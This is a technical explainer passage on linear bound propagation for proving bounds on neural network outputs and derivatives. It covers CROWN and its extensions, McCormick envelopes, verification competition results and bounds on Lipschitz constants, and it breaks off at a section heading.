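# Linear bound propagation for neural network outputs and their derivatives, and why no method yet covers every order

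## What it means to bound a network's output, and what "order" means

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and computes an output. It alternates between linear maps, which multiply by fixed weights and add constants, and simple nonlinear functions, which act on one number at a time. The most common nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Others, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, are smooth curves. A unit that computes one value of a nonlinear function is called a neuron.

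Linear bound propagation proves bounds on a neural network's output over a region of inputs. It encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines, then combines these lines through the network to get two linear functions of the input. The true output lies between these two functions throughout the region. Many properties worth proving also involve the output's derivatives, for which the technique is much less settled.

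### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a box of inputs (each coordinate lies in its own interval), and a property that should hold at every point of the box. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write it as F(x) > 0 for all x in the box, where F is the network together with whatever arithmetic expresses the property. Image classification is the standard example, and Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) use it in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. The box contains every image that differs from a given one by at most some ε in each pixel, and F is the smallest margin by which the score of the correct class exceeds that of any other. If F is positive throughout the box, no such change can alter the label.

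Testing cannot prove this, because each test gives the value of F at only one point and the box contains infinitely many. Even a coarse grid is impractical. The images of handwritten digits commonly used as a benchmark have 784 pixels, so trying just two values per pixel would take 2^784 tests. Searching for the worst point by following the slope of F downhill takes fewer tests, but it can miss that point. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an "eight" for which such a search, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no change of size 0.1 that caused a misclassification. Exhaustive search then found one that made the network answer "two". Testing can still disprove a property by finding a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019)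 reserves the word "unsound" for algorithms of this kind, which can only prove some of the false properties false.

### Sound and complete

The alternative is to compute a sound lower bound, a number L that F never falls below anywhere in the box. If L is positive, F is positive throughout the box, which proves the property. The best choice of L would be the true minimum of F, but finding it is NP-hard in general, so practical methods compute a lower value. A negative L is therefore inconclusive, because the property may fail somewhere or the bound may be loose. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) defines a sound analyser as one with three possible answers: verified, counterexample and unknown. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, explains that a sound verifier never certifies a network that is not robust, but may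 fail to certify one that is.

A complete verifier does not return "unknown" as its final answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) defines it as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time, but sets no limit on how long that may be.

### Intervals and straight lines

Interval bound propagation is the way to get a sound bound with the least computation. It starts from the intervals that define the box and passes them through the network one layer at a time. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the new midpoints are W times the old midpoints plus the layer's constants, and the new half-widths are |W| times the old half-widths, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. For an increasing function such as the ReLU, one applies the function to both ends of each interval.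 Gowal and colleagues note that the whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The price is that the method forgets where the numbers came from. Consider a network with one neuron and a connection that carries the input straight to the output:

f(x) = 1.5 + x − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1].

The true minimum of f is 0.5, at x = −1. Interval arithmetic bounds x to [−1, 1] and ReLU(x) to [0, 1], which gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, too low to prove that f(x) > 0. The bound is loose because it combines x = −1 with ReLU(x) = 1, although ReLU(x) equals 1 only at x = 1. This error accumulates in larger networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example of a small network whose true output range is [−33.0, 18.89], while interval arithmetic gives [−56, 32].

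How loose the intervals are depends on the network as well as the method. Gowal and colleagues put the interval bound into the training objective and found that training then adjusts the network until the bound becomes tight. On handwritten digits with changes of size 0.3, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification fell to 8.05%, from a previous best of 19.32%. This remedy is not available for a network that somebody else has already trained.

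Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on x, at least in part. Its basic step is a relaxation, the replacement of a nonlinear function by simpler functions that enclose it over a known range. On [−1, 1] the line (x + 1)/2 lies above the ReLU, touching it at both ends, and any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. Putting the upper line into the example gives

f(x) ≥ 1.5 + x − (x + 1)/2 = 1 + x/2,

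which is at least 0.5 on the box. That settles the query, and here the bound happens to be exact. With many inputs the last step is just as easy: a linear function is smallest over a box when each coordinate with a positive coefficient sits at its lower end and each coordinate with a negative coefficient at its upper end. In a deep network the lines have to pass through many layers, and the usual way of doing this is backward substitution, from the output towards the input.

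Linear steps need no relaxation, so linear bound propagation introduces no error on compositions of linear functions, as Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP*. Intervals can introduce error even there. If two neurons both output x, where x ranges over [−1, 1], and the next layer subtracts one from the other, intervals give [−2, 2] for a quantity that is always zero. The linear method's error comes entirely from the nonlinear steps, where the lines can fit the function more closely if they have to hold over a narrower range.

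### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, bounds each one separately, discards those the bounds settle, and splits the rest again. In the example above, cutting [−1, 1] at zero lets even the interval method find a positive lower bound. On [−1, 0] the ReLU is constantly 0 and the lower bound is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while on [0, 1] it is 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5. The cases are independent, which suits graphics processors, and Li and colleagues report handling tens of thousands at once.

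One can split the input box, as here, or the range of a neuron inside the network. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them and badly for images. Splitting a ReLU neuron at zero makes it linear on each side. Smooth functions have no such natural splitting point, but they matter more in what follows because second and higher derivatives are of little interest in a ReLU network. Shi and colleagues compute good splitting points for smooth functions in advance and store them in a table. On a network of sine neurons, their method raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

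Splitting often makes a verifier complete, but not automatically. Boetius, Leue and Sutter give bisection of the input box with interval bounds as one complete combination. This method settles a query when the true minimum is some distance from zero, but it can run forever when the minimum is exactly zero. With the subtracting neurons of the last section, for example, the property might be x − x ≥ 0. A piece of width w then always gets the lower bound −w, so the bisection never ends. Splitting neurons has a different problem, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) identified in *Fast and Complete*. Some combinations of cases are impossible because no input makes, say, the first neuron positive and the second negative. Plain bound propagation does not detect that such a case is empty and can leave it undecided even after every neuron has been split, so Xu and colleagues call a linear programming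 solver to check.

### Order and degree

The order of an expression is the highest derivative of the network's output with respect to its input that the expression contains. The output itself has order zero, its first partial derivatives (the Jacobian) have order one, and its second partial derivatives (the Hessian) have order two. Training also uses derivatives with respect to the weights, but these do not count towards the order.

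The order depends on the property being verified, not on the network. Suppose a network V is meant to certify that a controlled system settles down. If the system moves in discrete steps, V must be lower at the next state than at the current one. This condition compares two outputs of V, so it has order zero. If the system moves continuously, V must decrease along the motion. This condition involves the gradient of V, so it has order one.

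The higher orders matter for practical reasons:

- Sensitivity to input changes (order one): a bound on the gradient over a box limits how far the output can move when the input moves, and it would even turn a fine enough grid of tests into a proof.
- Safety of a controlled system (order one): a control barrier function marks out a region that a controller can keep the system inside, and the condition for a network to be one, as Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, set it out, contains the network's gradient multiplied by the system's dynamics.
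- Differential equations (usually order two to four): when a network serves as an approximate solution, the residual, meaning the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation at a point, contains whatever derivatives the equation contains.

The degree of a bound is different from the order of the expression it bounds. It is the degree of the polynomial in x that serves as the bound, so a constant bound has degree zero, a linear bound has degree one, and a quadratic bound has degree two. For the simplest sine network, f(x) = sin x on [0, 1], sin x ≥ x − x²/2 is a bound of degree two on an expression of order zero, and f″(x) = −sin x ≥ −x is a bound of degree one on an expression of order two. Interval bound propagation always yields bounds of degree zero and linear bound propagation yields bounds of degree one, whatever the order of the expression. The literature sometimes uses "first-order"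 and "second-order" for both degree and order, which makes it easy to mistake a quadratic bound on the output for a bound on its second derivative.

Any-order linear bound propagation would be a single procedure that takes a number k and returns sound linear bounds on the k-th derivatives of the output. This is still a goal, and researchers have mostly derived linear bounds for one order at a time.

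### Products and the McCormick envelope

A network's derivatives contain products of varying quantities, which the output of a plain network does not. If a neuron computes σ(g(x)), the chain rule gives its derivative as σ′(g(x)) · g′(x), where both factors vary with x. The second derivative, σ″(g(x)) · g′(x)² + σ′(g(x)) · g″(x), contains more such products. These products are not linear, so they too need a relaxation.

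The McCormick envelope is the standard set of linear bounds on a product ab. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (Göß, Krause and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1976 paper by McCormick. Suppose a lies in [p, q] and b lies in [r, s]. Then a − p, q − a, b − r and s − b are all at least zero, so multiplying either of the first two by either of the last two also gives a product that is at least zero. Expanding these four products gives four linear bounds on ab.

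| Starting point | Bound on ab | With a in [0, 1], b in [−1, 1] | At a = 0.5, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a − p)(b − r) ≥ 0 | ab ≥ ra + pb − pr | ab ≥ −a | −0.5 |
| (q − a)(s − b) ≥ 0 | ab ≥ sa + qb − qs | ab ≥ a + b − 1 | −0.5 |
| (q − a)(b − r) ≥ 0 | ab ≤ ra + qb − qr | ab ≤ −a + b + 1 | 0.5 |
| (a − p)(s − b) ≥ 0 | ab ≤ sa + pb − ps | ab ≤ a | 0.5 |

At a = 0.5, b = 0 the true product is 0 and the bounds are −0.5 and 0.5. The envelope is exact on the edges of the rectangle. At a = 1, for instance, the better lower and upper bounds both equal b.

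Flamm, Eichler and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling*, prove that the largest gap on each side is the product of the two widths divided by 4, and that it occurs at the midpoint of both intervals. Here that is 1 × 2 / 4 = 0.5. The gap below the product is the smaller of (a − p)(b − r) and (q − a)(s − b). If a sits a fraction u of the way along its interval and b a fraction v along its own, these are uv and (1 − u)(1 − v) times the product of the widths, and the smaller of uv and (1 − u)(1 − v) never exceeds 1/4. Halving one interval therefore halves the largest gap, and halving both divides it by four, which is why branch and bound also works on products.

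For a single product, the envelope and intervals give the same range, with ab between −1 and 1. The envelope can be tighter when the product is combined with other terms. For ab + a, intervals give [−1, 2]. The bound ab ≥ −a gives ab + a ≥ 0, and the bound ab ≤ a gives ab + a ≤ 2a ≤ 2, so the envelope gives the exact range, [0, 2].

The envelope has two lower planes, but linear bound propagation carries only one linear lower bound forward. That bound can be either plane or a weighted average of the two, which is also sound. Vertovec and colleagues use a weighted average, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each product.

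The envelope is the tightest possible if a and b can take every pair of values in the rectangle. In a derivative they usually cannot, because both are functions of the same x. Let a = x and b = 2x − 1 for x in [0, 1], which gives the same two intervals as before. The product is 2x² − x, whose minimum is −0.125. The two lower planes become −x and 3x − 2, and the best lower bound any combination of them gives over the whole interval is −0.5. This bound is looser because the envelope must hold for every pair (a, b) in the rectangle, while the pairs that occur form only a line across it. Göß and colleagues compute tighter envelopes when the permitted pairs fill a polygon instead of the full rectangle, though they describe finding useful polygons inside a large problem as a challenge in itself.

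## Order zero: CROWN and its successors

CROWN is the standard way of carrying linear bounds through a network. Huan Zhang and colleagues published it in 2018, and most of the strongest verifiers today build on it. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe it as equivalent to DeepPoly, another well-known analysis from the same period. A network with two neurons is enough to show how CROWN works and where it loses precision:

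y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), for x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

The true maximum of y is 2. Because y is convex, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. It equals 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 at the other two corners.

### Bounds on each neuron's input

Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the inputs of the two neurons. A relaxation of the ReLU has to hold over the whole range of its input, so we first find that range. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for both z1 and z2, which is exact because only one linear layer separates the neurons from the network's input.

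Intervals become loose in deeper layers, so CROWN treats the input of each deeper neuron as the output of a shorter network and bounds it first, using the same procedure. A network with L layers needs about L passes, each crossing up to L layers, so computation grows with the square of the depth. The variant CROWN-IBP takes less computation because it uses intervals for all the inner neurons and runs only the last pass, but its bounds are looser.

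### Lines for ReLU and for tanh

Suppose a ReLU neuron's input z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. Both are linear, so there is nothing to relax. A neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u, and then CROWN uses the bounds

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. In the example it is z/2 + 1 for both neurons.

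Joining the ends does not work for tanh, because the curve bends one way for negative z and the other way for positive z. On [−1, 1], the line between the ends runs below the curve on the right half. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give a recipe that works for tanh and many other functions. Choose a slope m, then shift the line mz upwards until it lies above the whole curve. The smallest shift that does this is

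b(m) = the maximum of tanh(z) − mz over [l, u].

This maximum occurs either at an end of the interval or at a point where the slope of tanh equals m. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z), so at such a point tanh(z) = ±√(1 − m). That leaves at most four points to check. The lower line comes from the minimum in the same way. On [−1, 1], where tanh runs from −0.762 to 0.762, two choices of slope give these upper lines:

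| Slope m | Upper line | Value at z = −1 | Value at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5z + 0.266 | −0.234 | 0.766 |
| 0.762 | 0.762z + 0.082 | −0.680 | 0.843 |

The flatter line is almost exact at the right end and poor at the left end, while the steeper line is fairly close everywhere. The other neurons determine which end matters, and therefore which line gives the better bound on the network's output. Some slopes can be ruled out. Kern and colleagues prove that if an upper line is steeper than every part of the curve's upper convex hull (the tightest concave function above the curve), a less steep line is at least as good over the whole interval. For tanh on [−1, 1], the useful slopes for the upper line run from about 0.42 to 0.82.

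### Backward substitution

CROWN now works from the output back to the input. The output of the example is 1 · ReLU(z1) + 1 · ReLU(z2). To get an upper bound, CROWN replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The sign matters because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Both coefficients are positive here, so

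y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1).

The next step substitutes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, which involves no approximation. The two x2 terms cancel, leaving

y ≤ x1 + 2.

The last step is to find the largest value of this line on the box, which is 3, at x1 = 1. Intervals alone give 4 because they allow both neurons to output 2 at once, which would require x1 = 2, outside the box.

A deeper network repeats the same two moves, one layer after another. Xu and colleagues write the resulting coefficients of x as a product of matrices,

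W(L) D(L−1) W(L−1) ⋯ D(1) W(1),

where W(i) holds the weights of layer i and D(i) is a diagonal matrix with the slope of the chosen line for each neuron. The offsets of the lines add up to a constant. Computing this product resembles the backward pass that trains a network, so it runs well on graphics processors.

The bound of 3 is still too high by 1, and better lines cannot lower it. At the point (1, 0), both z1 and z2 equal 1. Any line above the ReLU on [−2, 2] must be at least 0 at z = −2 and at least 2 at z = 2, so it must be at least 1.5 at z = 1. Two such lines add up to at least 3. This is a small example of the convex relaxation barrier, which limits every method that relaxes one neuron at a time.

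### General computation graphs

The original CROWN handled plain stacks of layers. The software library auto_LiRPA, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends it to any computation whose graph has no loops. The library has a rule for each supported operation that passes linear coefficients back to the operation's inputs. The supported operations include convolutions, pooling, sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions, and they suffice for architectures such as recurrent networks and Transformers. Researchers have since applied the same idea to graphs that compute derivatives.

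Graphs are harder to handle because one value can feed several later operations. In the earlier example, 1.5 + x − ReLU(x), the input x reaches the output both directly and through the ReLU, and the lower bound adds the coefficients from the two paths, 1 and −1/2. The order of processing matters when the shared value is the output of a nonlinear operation. If two paths lead back to the same tanh with coefficients 1 and −1, the coefficients sum to zero and the tanh drops out. Relaxing the tanh separately for each path would add unnecessary error. LeCates and Wu avoid this by counting, for each node, how many later nodes have yet to send their coefficients back, and processing the node only when that count reaches zero.

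### Optimised slopes

CROWN picks the slope α of each lower line by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN searches for the value that gives the best final bound. In the example, the lower lines give

y ≥ α1·z1 + α2·z2 = (α1 + α2)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2,

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the box is −2 times the larger of α1 and α2. Slopes of 1 give a lower bound of −2, and slopes of 0 give 0, the true minimum. In general, α-CROWN solves

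the maximum over α of the minimum over x of L(x, α),

where L is the linear lower bound that results from the slopes α. The minimum over x has a simple formula. For the maximum over α, the method follows the gradient and moves any slope that leaves [0, 1] back to the nearest end. Since every slope in the range is sound, one can stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound.

Upper bounds on the output can also depend on α, because a neuron with a negative coefficient contributes its lower line. For ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) on the same box, α = 1 gives an upper bound of 3, while any α up to 1/2 gives the true maximum, 2. The best slopes for the upper and lower output bounds usually differ, so LeCates and Wu optimise them separately.

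If the ranges of the inner neurons are fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as a linear programming solver working on the same relaxation. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than such a solver because it also optimises the slopes in the earlier backward passes that compute those ranges. This narrows the ranges and tightens the relaxations. The solver can't do the same, because letting the ranges vary would make its problem nonlinear. In their experiments, now dated, branch and bound with optimised slopes took an average of 82 seconds per property on the deepest of three image classifiers, compared with 1,846 seconds for the best method that used linear programming.

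LeCates and Wu re-examined the algorithm in 2026 when they wrote Luna, the first C++ implementation of α-CROWN. They noticed that the search sometimes loosens an inner neuron's range because doing so improves the output bound at that step, but the looser range can then worsen bounds elsewhere. Luna therefore keeps the best range found so far for every neuron. They compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of benchmark problems, giving both programs 20 optimisation steps. On CPUs, Luna's output ranges were narrower on average for five sets, equal for four and slightly wider for two. Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances within 300 seconds, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887.

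The largest difference in precision is about 10%, on a set of networks that approximate controllers, and the others are under 4%. With a graphics processor, both programs finished everything, and Luna was between 1.5 and 3.8 times faster. Part of the speedup probably comes from start-up time, since without one auto_LiRPA averaged at least 5 seconds on every set, even for networks with only a few thousand parameters. Luna is more limited than auto_LiRPA, since it can so far optimise slopes only for the ReLU.

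### Neuron splits and cutting planes

Optimised slopes cannot lower the upper bound of 3 in the example, but splitting neurons can. Each neuron is either on (z ≥ 0) or off (z < 0), which gives four cases. If both are on, y = 2x1. If only the first is on, y = x1 + x2, and if only the second is on, y = x1 − x2. If both are off, y = 0. None of these exceeds 2 anywhere in the box, so splitting lowers the bound to 2, which is the exact maximum.

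The lower bound shows what can go wrong. In the case where both neurons are on, y = 2x1, and the minimum of 2x1 over the box is −2. But both neurons can be on only where x1 ≥ |x2|, so the true minimum in this case is 0. Plain bound propagation makes the two ReLUs linear and then ignores the conditions z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. The method β-CROWN keeps these conditions by giving each one a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z1 and z2 are not negative in this case, subtracting multiples of them leaves a sound lower bound:

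y ≥ 2x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 1 the right-hand side is 0, which is exact. The multipliers need the same kind of search as the slopes, and β-CROWN optimises both together. The multipliers also handle the empty cases for which Xu and colleagues had needed a linear programming solver. Once every neuron is split, increasing the multipliers in an empty case raises the lower bound without limit.

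The number of cases can double with every split, so it helps to have stronger bounds before splitting. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for the real network but does not follow from the separate relaxations of its neurons. The example has a useful one:

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Writing ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2 turns the inequality into |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. This holds on the box because |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, and neither exceeds 1. The original right-hand side equals x1 + 1, which is at most 2, so y ≤ 2 without any splits. GCP-CROWN adds inequalities of this kind to bound propagation, again with a multiplier for each. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCP-CROWN gets them from a mixed-integer programming solver, which solves optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. A cut can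 be stronger than any pair of separate lines because it involves two neurons at once, but good cuts are hard to find in a network with thousands of neurons.

Splitting works differently for smooth functions, since neither half becomes linear. On [−1, 1], tanh lies between two lines of slope 0.762 that are 0.163 apart. After a split at zero, tanh on each half lies between two lines of the same slope that are 0.082 apart. The gap halves but does not close, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron many times. GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' method with the precomputed table of splitting points, extends branch and bound to smooth functions and to operations with several inputs, such as products.

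### Activation functions without hand-made rules

Each new activation function used to need its own derivation of sound lines. The alternative was to break the function into simpler operations and relax them one by one, which can be very loose. For example, the LiSHT function, x · tanh(x), has values between 0 and 0.762 on [−1, 1]. If a verifier treats it as a product of two separate quantities, one in [−1, 1] and the other in [−0.762, 0.762], the McCormick envelope gives a lower bound of −0.762 at best, while a line fitted to the whole function gives 0.

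Kern and colleagues use the shifting recipe to fit lines to whole functions. For functions such as GELU and Mish, which have no formula for the points where the slope equals m, they first enclose the function between two chains of short straight segments and apply the recipe to those chains. Building the chains soundly requires only a limit on how steep the function can be. They build the chains once, before searching over slopes, so each step of the search takes little computation. Their rules for the functions that both programs support take 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in the α-CROWN implementation.

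They tested the method on image classifiers that Paulsen and colleagues had trained. For handwritten digits, they took 100 images and allowed each pixel to change by 8/255. The table gives the number of images for which each method proved that the label cannot change. The second column is the number for which an attack found no counterexample, so no verifier could prove more.

| Activation | No counterexample found | Proved by α-CROWN | Proved by Kern and colleagues |
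|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 86 |

The gain was small for GELU, for which α-CROWN has a hand-made rule, and large for functions that α-CROWN breaks into parts. The two methods did almost equally well on sigmoid and tanh, which also have hand-made rules, with 33 images each for sigmoid and 21 against 20 for tanh. The new method was usually slower on the digits, though faster for Mish. Better lines did not help on colour images with LiSHT, where neither method proved anything, although the attack had failed on 56 of the 100 images.

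### Input regions that are not boxes

CROWN is also loose when the input region is a ball instead of a box. A ball limits the Euclidean length of the change, so one input can change a lot only if the others change little. Ordinary relaxations use only the separate range of each neuron, so they lose this connection and in effect replace the ball with the box around it. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

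Chiu and colleagues correct this by keeping bound propagation's slopes and computing a better constant term. Suppose the inputs of the two-neuron example lie in the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1. Each of z1 and z2 then ranges over [−√2, √2], and the ordinary lines give y ≤ x1 + 1.41, which is at most 2.41. But z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 2, so z1 and z2 cannot both be near √2. This constraint lowers the constant from 1.41 to 1 and the bound to 2, the true maximum on the disc. The improved constant comes from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that can represent how variables depend on each other. Full semidefinite methods need a matrix with n² entries for a layer of n neurons, while their method, SDP-CROWN, adds one parameter per layer.

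On a colour-image classifier with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 test images. An attack showed that no method could verify more than 72.5%. The other bound propagation methods verified far fewer: 2.5% for α-CROWN, 5% for β-CROWN and 6% for GCP-CROWN. A much cruder method, which multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, verified 47.5% in about a second.

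Chiu and colleagues had trained the networks to keep those stretch factors small, which favours this kind of result because it helps the crude method in particular. Their proof that the constant can improve by a factor of up to √n covers only a single ReLU layer with the ball centred at zero, so the evidence for deeper networks is experimental. On the smallest network tested, GCP-CROWN verified 41% of the images and SDP-CROWN 32.5%, so splitting and cuts can still do better when there is enough compute to run them. A full semidefinite method reached 53% there, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other networks.

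### The verification competition

In the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), the organisers compare complete tools by running them all on rented machines of equal cost. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines all the extensions from auto_LiRPA to GenBaB, won every year from 2021 to 2025. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

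The results for 2026 appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, including aircraft collision avoidance, power systems, malware detection and image classification. These are the top four tools, together with a deliberately simple one, SuperSimple:

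| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if all three fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that most of the winner's proofs depend on splitting, cuts or other methods beyond a single run of bound propagation. The comparison is rough, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results for only 17 of the benchmarks.

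Vibecheck, a new tool, came close to winning. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced it in two months by instructing Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write the code. It too combines bound propagation, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues conclude that tools of this type performed best, as they had the year before.

In one of the new benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. He tested 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The tool failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5%, within that time. On one of the wider networks, it failed to settle 14%.

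A proof from these tools also depends on the computer's arithmetic. Bound propagation assumes exact numbers, but most tools compute with rounded ones, so LeCates and Wu describe Luna's guarantees as sound only up to rounding error. Rounding also affects counterexamples in the competition, because an input very close to the boundary of a property can count as a violation on one machine and not on another. In 2026 the organisers began checking each counterexample against the exact limits on the input, using one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof.

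## First derivatives of ReLU networks: local Lipschitz constants

The local Lipschitz constant of a network over a box is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs in the box. The ratio depends on how change is measured, and for boxes the natural measure is the largest change in any single coordinate, called the ℓ∞ norm. If the constant is 50 under this measure and two images in the box differ by at most 0.01 in each pixel, their outputs differ by at most 0.5.

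### From the constant to the Jacobian

Suppose f has one output and a gradient everywhere. On the straight line from one input to another, each small step changes the output by at most

|∂f/∂x1| + ⋯ + |∂f/∂xn|

times the size of the step. The largest value of this sum in the box is the Lipschitz constant, so any sound upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the constant. If the network has several outputs, each row of the Jacobian has its own sum, and the largest sum counts.

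*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) uses such bounds to prove that a label cannot change. If the correct class leads another class by a margin of 3 and the margin has Lipschitz constant 10, no input change smaller than 0.3 can reduce the margin to zero, provided the constant holds out to that distance. Since the constant is smaller on smaller boxes, the paper gets a larger safe radius by adding up the possible change over 30 boxes of increasing size. Bounds on single entries of the Jacobian can also show that one entry stays positive throughout a box, which means the gradient is never zero there.

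In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (2020), Jordan and Dimakis prove that Lipschitz constants are hard even to approximate. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true value for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. Every polynomial-time method must therefore be very loose on some networks. Their own method, LipMIP, encodes both the network and its chain rule as a mixed-integer program, which gives the exact constant but can take exponential time.

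### The Clarke Jacobian

A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive inputs, but no derivative at zero. The Clarke Jacobian extends the derivative to such points. At a point x, it is the set of all limits of ordinary Jacobians at differentiable points approaching x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For the ReLU at zero, this set is the interval [0, 1]. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the local Lipschitz constant on an open region equals the largest norm of any matrix in the Clarke Jacobians at points in that region.

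The chain rule can give the wrong slope at a kink. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 and so computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. If each ReLU's slope at zero can instead be any value in [0, 1], the chain rule gives every value from 0 to 2. That set contains the true slope, so an upper bound that covers the whole set is sound, though possibly loose. Jordan and Dimakis also show that, for all networks except a set of measure zero in the space of weights, the chain rule with slopes chosen freely in this way gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian.

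### The chain rule as a second graph

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, treat the chain rule as one more computation to bound. For a network with n linear layers they start from Jn = Wn, the weights of the last layer, and compute

Ji = Ji+1 · Δi · Wi,

where Δi is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each ReLU in layer i. The final matrix J1 is the Jacobian with respect to the input. These steps form a second graph attached to the network's own graph, and a last node computes the norm of J1. Backward substitution then runs through the second graph just as CROWN runs through the first.

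The ReLU slopes connect the two graphs. Ordinary bound propagation gives the range [l, u] of each neuron's input. If the range lies on one side of zero, the slope is fixed at 0 or 1, so multiplying by it is a linear step. If the range contains zero, the slope can be anything in [0, 1].

The two-neuron network of the last section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows the procedure. Let s1 and s2 be the two slopes, both unknown on the box. The Jacobian is

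(s1 + s2, s1 − s2),

and its norm, |s1 + s2| + |s1 − s2|, is twice the larger slope. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 2. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices, the crudest method, gives 4. For the second graph, the first entry lies in [0, 2], so its absolute value is the entry itself. The second lies in [−1, 1], where the best upper line for the absolute value is the constant 1. The norm is then at most s1 + s2 + 1, which is at most 3.

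The substitution ends at the constant matrix Wn, not at the input x, so the final bound is a number (a bound of degree zero), even though the method uses linear bounds between the entries of successive Jacobians. The input matters only through the ranges that determine which slopes are uncertain. This is a choice, because the slope of ReLU is a step function, which can also be bounded by sloped lines. For example, the slope of ReLU(z) is at most 1 + z for z in [−1, 1].

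### The product of a Jacobian entry and a slope

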